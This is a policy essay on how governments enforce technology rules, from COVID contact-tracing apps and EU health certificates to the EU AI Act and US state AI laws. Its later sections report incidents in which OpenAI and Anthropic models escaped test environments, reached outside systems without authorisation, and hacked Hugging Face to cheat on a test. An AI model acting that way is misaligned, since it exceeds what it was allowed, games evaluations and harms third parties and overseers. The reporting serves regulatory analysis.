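Britain tried to work around the restriction and tested its own centralised app on the Isle of Wight. PoliticsHome's *NHS coronavirus app to be scrapped after only detecting 4% of contacts* reported that in field tests the app detected 4% of iPhones and 75% of Android phones, while the companies' system detected 99%. On 18 June the government switched to the companies' system. Buchan (2020) reported in *Coronavirus* that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, blamed Apple for refusing to change its system. After an investigation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2020) also blamed a desire for data and quarrels between agencies. Germany launched its app in mid-June and Britain in late September, so Britain's extra seven weeks of trying put it about 14 weeks behind.

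Britain and France have large budgets and capable engineers, but neither could get Apple and Google to change a software setting so that its app could track contacts in the background. They could in principle have passed laws to compel Apple, but the legislation and the court case that followed would have taken longer than the emergency lasted. The companies also had a good argument for refusing, since a feature that let one government's app do this would be available to every government.

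### What the apps achieved

| App | Design | Use | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales (NHS COVID-19) | Decentralised | 28% of the population, late 2020 | 284,000 or 594,000 cases prevented in three months |
| Australia (COVIDSafe), New South Wales | Centralised | 22% of cases | 17 extra contacts in six months |
| France (StopCovid) | Centralised | 1.9 million downloads in three weeks | 14 warnings sent |
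| Singapore (TraceTogether) | Centralised | 93% of cases, 2021–22 | Contacts warned 9.8 hours sooner |

These apps can detect a contact only if both people use the app. If a fraction u of the population uses it and users mix evenly with everyone else, it can detect only u² of all contacts. That is about 5% at 22% uptake, 8% at 28%, and 87% at 93%. In practice users cluster, which raises these percentages somewhat.

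The evidence is best for England and Wales. In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) used two methods to estimate how many cases the app prevented between its launch and the end of 2020. The first multiplied the number of warnings sent by the chance that the recipient was infected (about 6%) and by how far a warning reduced the spread, which gave 284,000 cases. The last factor is the weak point, because they assumed that quarantine prevented 61% of onward infections, although in one survey only 11% of people in quarantine said they had followed the rules properly. The second method compared neighbouring local authorities that had had similar case rates before the launch. Areas where more people used the app had fewer cases afterwards, which implied that it prevented 594,000 cases in a period when 1.9 million occurred. People who install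 the app may also be more careful, so this figure is more likely to be too high.

A change to the software provides better evidence that the app caused the reduction. At the end of October 2020 its operators lowered the level of risk that triggered a warning, and each case began to produce 2.9 times as many warnings. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the estimated effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. It estimates that the app prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year, with a plausible range of 4,600 to 13,000 deaths. Some of the authors worked for the health agency that ran the app or for Zühlke, an engineering firm that helped build it. But even the low end of the range supports the main finding that the app did some good.

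Compulsion helped uptake in England too. In spring 2021 the government required visitors to some public places to leave their details, which was easiest to do by scanning a code with the app. Active users rose from about 13.5 million to 18 million by July. Then warnings became so frequent that newspapers wrote of a "pingdemic", and by late September the number of users with contact tracing switched on had fallen by about a quarter from its peak.

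Australia's COVIDSafe app added little to manual contact tracing in New South Wales. *Effectiveness of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales, Australia* (Vogt, Haire and colleagues, 2021) covers all 619 locally infected cases over the age of 12 in the state between May and November 2020. Only 137 had used the app. Contact tracers opened the data of 92, and the app had recorded no contacts for 60 of those. The other 32 cases produced 205 suggested contacts, of whom 79 had been close contacts. The rest included neighbours on the other side of a wall and people waiting in separate cars at a testing clinic. Tracers had already found 62 of the 79 by interview, and none of the remaining 17 turned out to be infected. Staff complained that the app missed many contacts on iPhones, as the first version of Britain's app had, and that it added to their work. By April 2021 it had cost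 A$7.7 million, according to the team's summary, *The COVIDSafe app was designed to help contact tracers* (2022).

Low use and poor software are only part of the reason. New South Wales had about 100 cases a month, and its tracers found roughly 41 close contacts for each. In England and Wales during the winter surge, manual tracers reached an average of 1.8 contacts per case, and the app reached 4.4 for each user who agreed to share a result. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because definitions differed and England was under lockdown for part of the time, but they suggest that an app adds most where staff are overwhelmed. Kendall and colleagues also found that manual tracers reached fewer contacts per case whenever cases rose, while the software could handle any number.

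France launched StopCovid on 2 June 2020 using its own centralised design, without Apple's help. In its first three weeks, the app sent 14 warnings. The government relaunched it in October as TousAntiCovid, and it became widely used in 2021, when it could store the pass people needed to enter restaurants. Many people had it for the pass rather than for tracing, so its download figures are a poor measure of how many contacts it could detect.

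Singapore went furthest in making its app universal. It offered a small plastic token to people without a suitable phone, and from May 2021 it required the app or token for check-in at higher-risk places. *Use of a digital contact tracing system in Singapore to mitigate COVID-19* (Chow, Lim and colleagues, 2023) covers the 467,000 cases from August 2021 to February 2022 and reports that 93% had a registered phone or token. Automatic warnings reached contacts after 18.3 hours on average, compared with 28.1 hours when staff were involved. They were less precise, as 3.6% of recipients later tested positive, against 6.2% of those who received the same type of warning from staff. The study, which officials from the health ministry and the government's technology agency co-wrote, does not estimate how many infections the system prevented.

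Singapore could make people carry the app, but it let them decide whether to share their data after testing positive, and only 52% did. If people mixed evenly, the system could detect about 45% of contacts (0.93 × 0.52 × 0.93), roughly half the share expected from registration alone.

### Compulsion and misuse

China's health codes relied on location records and scans at entrances instead of Bluetooth, so Apple's restriction on the iPhone did not affect them. The codes began in Hangzhou in February 2020 and spread to hundreds of cities within weeks, mostly inside Alipay and WeChat, the payment and messaging apps that nearly everyone with a phone already used. The two companies behind these apps could hardly refuse the state. The system combined travel records, test results and users' own declarations to give each person a colour. Green allowed free movement, and yellow or red meant quarantine.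 Guards at stations, shops and housing compounds checked the codes, and anyone without a green one could do very little.

China's health codes let officials confine a particular person without sending anyone to the door, which was an unusual kind of coercive capacity. China reported very few infections until 2022, but it also used closed borders, mass testing and lockdowns, so it is impossible to say how much the codes contributed. The codes didn't depend on trust, and nothing in their design limited their use to disease control.

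In April 2022 several small rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. When depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in June to demand their money, their health codes turned red, though they had not been near an outbreak. Some codes turned red after their owners scanned a Zhengzhou code from another province. After an outcry on Chinese social media, the city's disciplinary body found that officials had deliberately given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and it punished five of the officials. The punishment came within about two weeks, but from the same party hierarchy that ran the codes. Depositors had no court or independent regulator they could turn to quickly, and without the publicity they might have stayed confined.

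Singapore's misuse was milder and was legal under its law. Ministers had promised that the government would use TraceTogether data only to trace contacts. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could demand the data for criminal investigations under their ordinary powers, and another soon confirmed that they had already done so in a murder case. The government apologised for the false assurance and passed a law the next month limiting police use to seven types of serious crime. About 78% of residents had joined TraceTogether by then, many because the government had announced that public places would require people to use it.

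The damage to trust is difficult to measure because people who needed the token to enter a shopping centre kept it whatever they thought of the police. They could still choose whether to upload their data, and half declined. Chow and colleagues suggest pandemic fatigue and fewer phone calls from health officers as reasons. Fear of the police is another possible reason, but it can't be tested with their data. A decentralised app would have avoided the problem, because the government would have had no list of contacts to give the police.

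### A certificate that small states could join

The European Union's COVID certificate succeeded at a much simpler task, which was to let travellers prove that they had been vaccinated, had recovered or had tested negative. A border guard in Portugal could not check a clinic's records in Estonia. The European Commission proposed a common certificate in March 2021, and the law took effect on 1 July.

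The system uses digital signatures. A national health authority puts the certificate's facts into a QR code and signs it with a secret key. It sends the matching public key to the Commission's gateway, and every participating country downloads the keys. A guard's phone can then confirm that the authority issued the certificate and that nobody has altered it. No health records pass through the gateway, so countries did not have to connect their databases or trust one another with the records.

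Countries in the EU Digital COVID Certificate scheme relied on each other's certificates, much as medicines regulators rely on each other's assessments. The Commission published free software for issuing and reading certificates, which spared small governments most of the cost. Some 51 countries and territories outside the EU also joined, among them San Marino, Togo and Cape Verde, and members issued more than 2.3 billion certificates before the law behind the scheme expired in June 2023. WHO then took over the technology for a worldwide system.

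Every government had a strong reason to join before the summer holidays, and travellers wanted certificates without being threatened with fines. But a certificate's signature confirmed only who had issued it, not whether the holder had been vaccinated, so the system depended on honest staff and good security at every clinic and office with a signing key. In October 2021, working certificates in the name of Adolf Hitler circulated online, apparently because someone had broken into an issuing system, and police in several countries caught health workers selling false vaccination records.

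Small states could use the same method to share AI test results, so that each could confirm which laboratory had tested which version of a model. This would remove forgery and delay, but states still would not know whether the test was any good. The risk of a general-purpose model is also far harder to describe in a barcode than a vaccination is.

### From public apps to AI rules

The dispute with Apple is the part of this history most relevant to AI regulation. A regulator that needs a developer's cooperation to examine a model is in a similar position to a health ministry that needed Apple to allow background Bluetooth. European governments approached Apple separately and with different designs, and once Germany gave way, the others had less bargaining power. A joint demand from 27 countries might also have failed, but Apple could not have dismissed it as one ministry's preference.

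The pandemic's lesson about speed applies more narrowly to AI. The British app became more effective because its operators could change a threshold five weeks after launch without going back to parliament. An AI agency that has to amend a regulation whenever a test becomes outdated will always be late, so it needs the legal authority to revise its tests itself.

The findings on trust apply less well to AI regulation. Infection control depended on millions of people wearing masks and staying at home without supervision, and trust in their neighbours plausibly affected whether they did. A rule for frontier developers depends on perhaps a dozen companies, whose conduct has little to do with survey measures of trust in their home country. Trust matters there mainly among people who hold information that the regulator needs. An engineer who reports a hidden test result, or a company that discloses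 its model's weaknesses, has to believe that the agency will not pass the information to the police, a spy agency or a rival. Singapore wrote its limits on data use into law only after the disclosure, and an AI agency would do better to have such limits from the start.

Running a public app is also different from making a company comply with a law. A government that builds an app chooses the engineers, owns the data and can withdraw the product if it fails, as Britain did with its first app. Users have reasons to avoid infection and nothing to gain from deceiving the software. A developer facing a costly rule may have a reason to mislead the regulator and lawyers to help it resist the rule. Britain's success with its second app is therefore weak evidence that it could enforce an AI law.

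The data-protection authorities that supervised the apps did work much closer to AI enforcement. In June 2020, Norway's authority told the public health institute that it intended to ban the country's first app, which collected location data centrally, and the institute switched the app off and deleted the data. The app was working fairly well at the time. *Nationwide rollout reveals efficacy of epidemic control through digital contact tracing* (Elmokashfi, Sundnes and colleagues, 2021) measured the app's technical success in tracing contacts at 80%, and estimated that manual tracers could not have found at least 11% of the contacts it discovered. The authority did not need more engineering skill than the developers, because it had the power to stop the app and a clear legal objection.

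The French data protection authority, the CNIL, had to examine how the StopCovid app worked. It gave an opinion on the decree authorising the app in *Deliberation n° 2020-056 from 25 May 2020* and inspected the app after its launch. The decree covered only contacts close and long enough to pose a risk, but inspectors found that the first version uploaded a user's whole contact history. In July the CNIL gave the health ministry a month to comply, and by September it had closed the case. A small team of specialists had found the discrepancy and had it corrected within a summer. Their task was easier than an AI regulator's will be, because the developers had published much of the code and the ministry did not appeal.

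## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, requires officials to check products that private companies develop in secret and replace every few months.

The Act divides enforcement between two levels. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Both began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The division fits the structure of the industry, because only a few dozen companies offer general-purpose models in Europe, while many thousands sell or use systems built on them. It also stops a large developer from choosing its supervisor by choosing where to put its European headquarters,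 as it can under data-protection law.

### The Commission's powers

Providers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists the articles that have since taken effect:

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
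| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to correct a breach or take the model off the market |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The €15 million figure matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of any larger turnover exceeds €15 million. The powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters, and the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing an information request, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, so a developer cannot avoid a fine by withholding evidence.

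The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which it calls models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. On paper, the Commission can carry out every step of enforcement, from identifying a company to excluding it from the market, so it would score high on an index of formal powers like the one La Porta and colleagues built for securities regulators.

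### What the staff numbers count

Published figures for the AI Office's staff count different things. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36 people. Three days later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, put the new enforcement team at 38. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the whole office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the 40 have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The figures of 36, 38 and 40 probably describe the same unit at slightly different times.

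The figure of 140 overstates the number of people who enforce the Act. The European Commission lists six units in the office, and several of them promote AI in fields such as robotics and health instead of regulating it. The figure of 36 is too low because it leaves out the regulation and compliance unit, which employs people who can build a legal case.

The number 160 also has two meanings. In autumn 2025 it was the planned size of the whole office, which had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by year-end, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In 2026 eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to reach 160 staff by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech summary of the letter, compares that figure with the enforcement team of 36. On that reading, the signatories want the team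 to more than quadruple, whereas an office-wide target of 160 would add only about 20 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already asked for at least 200 in the safety and compliance units alone.

The Commission announced in May 2024 that the office would employ more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, but it took about two years to reach that number. Transformer gives several reasons for the slow hiring. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, while leading engineers at AI companies can earn millions. More money would solve that problem but not the others. Applicants have to be EU citizens, and the Commission feels pressure to balance nationalities. Recruitment takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two employees have also left for Britain's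 AI Security Institute.

The office can also draw on outsiders. The Commission has appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), and the Act allows it to hire independent specialists to evaluate a model. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the office plans to recruit 53 more staff to centralise enforcement and run a sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can try out new systems. Another Commission team already oversees ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises work by a researcher at the think tank interface, who recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments.

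Whether 36 people are enough depends on how many companies they have to examine closely. If a dozen providers have models with systemic risk, there are three officials for each. American thrift supervisors in the 1980s handled up to three thrifts each, so the AI Office would have up to nine times as many people per company. But officials can't judge a frontier model from paperwork the way supervisors could judge a thrift from its loan files. Two serious investigations with ten people on each would occupy more than half the unit, leaving 16 people to watch the other ten companies. With 160 staff, the same investigations would occupy an eighth of the unit.

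### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than 30 providers had received requests, as TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports. Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went particularly to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or not published a summary of their training data.

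Sending letters to 30 companies takes little work and shows whether the Office knows whom the rule covers, but reading the replies takes longer. The Office also opened a complaints tool, a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, and a confidential tool for whistleblowers. These help a small team choose its targets, and AI Founders expects complaints, not random audits, to drive enforcement in the next few years. The Gujarat inspections suggested that targeted enforcement need not be weak. But the pollution regulator there could guess which factories were dirty, while the AI Office depends on complainants to notice problems.

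Accidents at two companies soon gave it something more specific to investigate. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the test they were taking. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

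Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security and risk assessment (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

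On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had used the first of them and was considering whether to go further. That is quick for a new agency, but officials still have to do the harder work of testing what the companies say, proving a breach and defending the result in court.

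Political will is also uncertain. In September, the *New York Times* reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical drawbacks of acting alone, according to Uuk. Voss, who belongs to the same party as von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. In November, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked for the capacity to verify what developers report about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, a difficulty that bank supervisors also had under Basel II.

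### The research exemption

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its provider puts it on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers told Euronews that the Commission therefore has no authority over them. Lawmakers included the exemption so that developers could probe a model for dangerous behaviour without breaking the law when they find it. If the Commission punishes a company for an accident during a safety test, other companies may test less or disclose less about what went wrong.

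The Commission has arguments too. The Act tells providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may arise from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. That duty would mean little if the exemption covered everything that happens during development. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also covers only testing before a model's release. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship, and if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe, a later test of it would fall outside the exemption.

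The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but this is a weaker argument against applying it here. The Act uses that phrase for trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan for its models to leave the laboratory and reach Hugging Face's servers.

This dispute concerns legal authority, so hiring more staff would not settle it. Even if the AI Office had 500 engineers who could reconstruct both escapes minute by minute, it could still lose if the EU's Court of Justice reads the exemption broadly. BaFin had a similar problem with Wirecard, and Germany had to change the law to solve it. If the Commission loses, the EU would have to amend the Act, and countries that modelled their laws on it might have to amend theirs. The Commission can reduce this risk by resting its case partly on duties that clearly apply to models already on sale, but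 that would leave open whether anyone supervises the most capable models before their release.

### National authorities

Each member state had to name its authorities by 2 August 2025 and tell the Commission which of them would act as the single contact point for market surveillance. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had notified a contact point, according to a briefing by the Parliament's research service that 高 cites. The count may understate how many governments had chosen an authority, because some had picked one without completing the legal steps. It also doesn't measure whether the chosen bodies had staff who could examine an AI system.

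Denmark was among the first countries to pass the necessary law. Its parliament did so in May 2025, and the law took effect on the day of the deadline. Denmark gave the leading role to its Agency for Digital Government and divided the remaining duties between the data protection authority and the body that administers the courts. All three already existed, so the government did not have to create an agency. Spain, by contrast, created a specialised AI agency in 2023, before the Act had passed, but its law on penalties was still a draft at the deadline.

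Wealthy, well-administered countries have not always named their authorities sooner. Denmark did so relatively early, but the German government collapsed in November 2024, and the cabinet approved a bill naming the country's authorities only in February 2026. Elections, coalition bargaining and disputes between ministries can delay a law even in a highly capable state.

Eight countries are also too few to reveal much about the effect of wealth. If wealth made no difference, six or more of the eight early countries would still be among the 13 richest of the 27 members about 8% of the time, so a split of six to two could easily be luck. Seven or more would be persuasive, since chance alone would produce that only about 1% of the time. Even then, the finding would concern how quickly governments complete paperwork, and a country can name an authority on time but give it only two employees.

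The lack of national authorities has mattered less than it might have, because the EU has postponed the duties that would give them most of their work. These concern high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, education or medical devices. 高 gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
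| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Transparency rules that took effect in August 2026 require chatbots to identify themselves as AI and companies to label deepfakes. New bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026.

The postponement points partly to a lack of capacity, because both the technical standards that companies needed and the authorities were late. It also points to a lack of will, since the *New York Times* found that fears about Europe's competitiveness had slowed the Act. Delay can also prolong the problem it is meant to solve, because a finance ministry has little reason to pay for inspectors who will have nothing to inspect until late 2027. Once the duties apply, they may work best in countries that already regulate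 well, as EU securities law did.

### Data protection as a forerunner

The EU has tried before to regulate a few very large technology companies through small public agencies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Cross-border cases go mainly to the authority in the country where the company has its European headquarters. Because Google, Meta, TikTok and many others have theirs in Ireland, the Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead regulator for much of the industry.

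The Irish agency's budget rose from about €12 million in 2018 to about €26 million in 2023, when it had roughly 200 staff. Meta took in more than the 2023 budget in less than two hours. Germany's federal and state authorities together employed more than a thousand people, but they could not take the lead on companies based in Dublin. Much of Europe's enforcement capacity was thus in countries that could not lead these cases. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models by making the Commission responsible for enforcement.

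On the day the GDPR took effect, the campaigner Max Schrems's organisation filed complaints alleging that Facebook, Instagram and others were forcing users to accept the use of their data. The Irish authority announced its decisions on Facebook and Instagram in January 2023, more than four and a half years later. The French authority decided a complaint against Google from the same week in under eight months and fined the company €50 million. The French authority had about as many staff then as the Irish one would have five years later, but it also had an easier procedure. Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions, so the French authority could rule without first seeking agreement from authorities across Europe.

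The fines were nevertheless large:

| Company | Authority | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (transfers of data to the United States) | Ireland | 2023 | €1.2 billion |
| Amazon | Luxembourg | 2021 | €746 million |
| TikTok | Ireland | 2025 | €530 million |
| Instagram | Ireland | 2022 | €405 million |
| WhatsApp | Ireland | 2021 | €225 million |

These figures are a poor measure of capacity. Luxembourg's authority had only a few dozen staff but could impose one of the largest fines because Amazon has its European headquarters there. Companies have also appealed against most of the big fines, so years later Ireland had collected only a small part of its fines.

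Staff numbers did not determine the size of the Irish fines. Ireland first proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other countries' authorities objected, and their joint board required a reassessment that raised the fine to €225 million. In the case about data transfers, Ireland proposed no fine, and the board ordered one. Irish officials had investigated both cases but favoured lighter penalties than their colleagues did. If the Commission is similarly lenient towards an AI developer, no board of other regulators can order a larger fine.

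One reading of this history is that small staffs limit enforcement. A company that expects a decision to take four years, with an appeal to follow, can keep the profits in the meantime. The largest fine, against Meta, was about 1% of its yearly turnover, a quarter of the legal maximum. If the Commission also fined developers a quarter of the maximum, the hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion would pay €150 million. Saving €60 million on safety tests would then be profitable on average if the chance of a fine was below 40%.

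A few cases can arguably discipline a concentrated industry, even when small agencies bring them. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, with fewer than 200 staff, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way for users to object to training on their data, and an age check. That summer Norway's authority banned Meta from targeting advertisements at people based on their behaviour without their consent. The daily fine of one million kroner, or about €90,000, was trivial for Meta, but in the autumn the European Data Protection Board extended the ban across Europe, and Meta began asking users to consent or pay. In August 2024 Ireland's authority took X, formerly Twitter, to court for using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and within days X agreed to suspend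 the practice.

In these cases, orders to stop worked faster than fines. Each company had a valuable service in Europe and could not wait out an order the way it could wait out an appeal against a fine. The Commission has comparable power under Article 93. It has only a few dozen providers to watch, so one order against a leading developer would be a warning to all the others.

But the data-protection cases mostly concerned conduct that outsiders could see. Anyone could read Meta's terms, and users could tell whether ChatGPT asked their age. Users can't see whether a developer has tested a model properly, so outsiders cannot file a well-founded complaint if it hasn't. Officials have to find such failures by examining the company's work, which takes many more people. The public learned of the escapes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests only because the companies disclosed them.

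## The United States, Britain, China and South Korea

The European Commission has wide powers over AI developers but few people to use them. Four other governments have a different mix of legal powers and staff. Britain employs more than a hundred people who can test frontier models but has given them no power over the developers. China has strict rules and a large administration to apply them, though most of the rules concern forbidden content. South Korea has a broad AI law with very small fines. In the United States, California and New York regulate frontier developers while the federal government tries to stop states from regulating AI.

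| | Main duties | Enforcing body | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | The same, and register with the state | Financial regulator and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Britain | None specific to frontier models | None | None |
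| China | Pass a security assessment before launch, register, and label AI content | Cyberspace Administration | Fines and removal of the service |
| South Korea | Label AI content and manage the risks of high-impact systems and the largest models | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Future of Privacy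 Forum, *California’s SB 53*). The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025).

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state lets them choose their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, which public bodies check. The report urges California to improve its ability to evaluate models, which may be hard, judging by where the report's contributors now work. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

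The maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. That may be enough to make a company publish a document. But the hypothetical developer that could save €60 million by skipping its safety tests would still save money even if the attorney general caught it every time and proved 50 separate violations. The company also writes the framework that officials hold it to, so strict enforcement gives it a reason to promise less next time.

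The first accusation came within weeks, in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Settling such a dispute requires officials who understand a company's promises and its internal work well enough to compare them.

The escapes from OpenAI's test environment that summer exposed gaps in state law that more staff at California's Office of Emergency Services would not fix. State officials said that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 generally requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, and it sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion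 in damage. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable in Europe, but warns that future ones may not be. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws requiring a report do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

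Attorney General Rob Bonta therefore used older legal tools. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which long predate SB 53.

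Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only days later, from Hugging Face. He also says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has examined these claims yet. But if the last one is accurate, his office used an ordinary investigation to get a figure that the state's AI law had not brought out.

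Bonta's complaint also describes how a company can obstruct the second step of enforcement, obtaining documents. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his demand that "far more is required". California has one of the largest state legal departments in the country, and the complaint lists eight of its lawyers under Bonta's name. The state still has to ask a judge for help to see the records, and then needs someone who can interpret them.

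California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in February that his office was "beefing up" its AI expertise, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. A bill that would require such a programme, with a dedicated team of legal and technical staff, had been in committee since August 2025 (CalMatters). An attorney general can build the team without the bill, but a successor could disband it.

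Other states have also used general law. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it had concealed the dangers of ChatGPT while marketing it to children and others (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Fifteen states then jointly demanded answers about the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Both Florida and Pennsylvania have Republican attorneys general, so the states that pass AI laws are not the only ones willing to act against a developer. These cases suit the states' existing capacity, because consumer lawyers are used to comparing what a company told the public with what it did.

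OpenAI has since asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company may sincerely want clearer duties, but large firms can also gain from rules that smaller rivals find expensive, as Djankov and colleagues observed of regulation in general.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Developers must register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. Registration gives New York a list of the companies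 it supervises, which many regulators have to compile themselves.

Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The registration portal opened on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James set up a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*; Compliance Week, 2026, *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit*). So the state had enforcers in place before the duties began. The EU did the same with its AI Office, but most of its member states did not. New York has yet to show that its enforcers can judge a safety framework. Hochul also launched a $55 million AI research centre at Binghamton University, but its researchers will not inspect companies.

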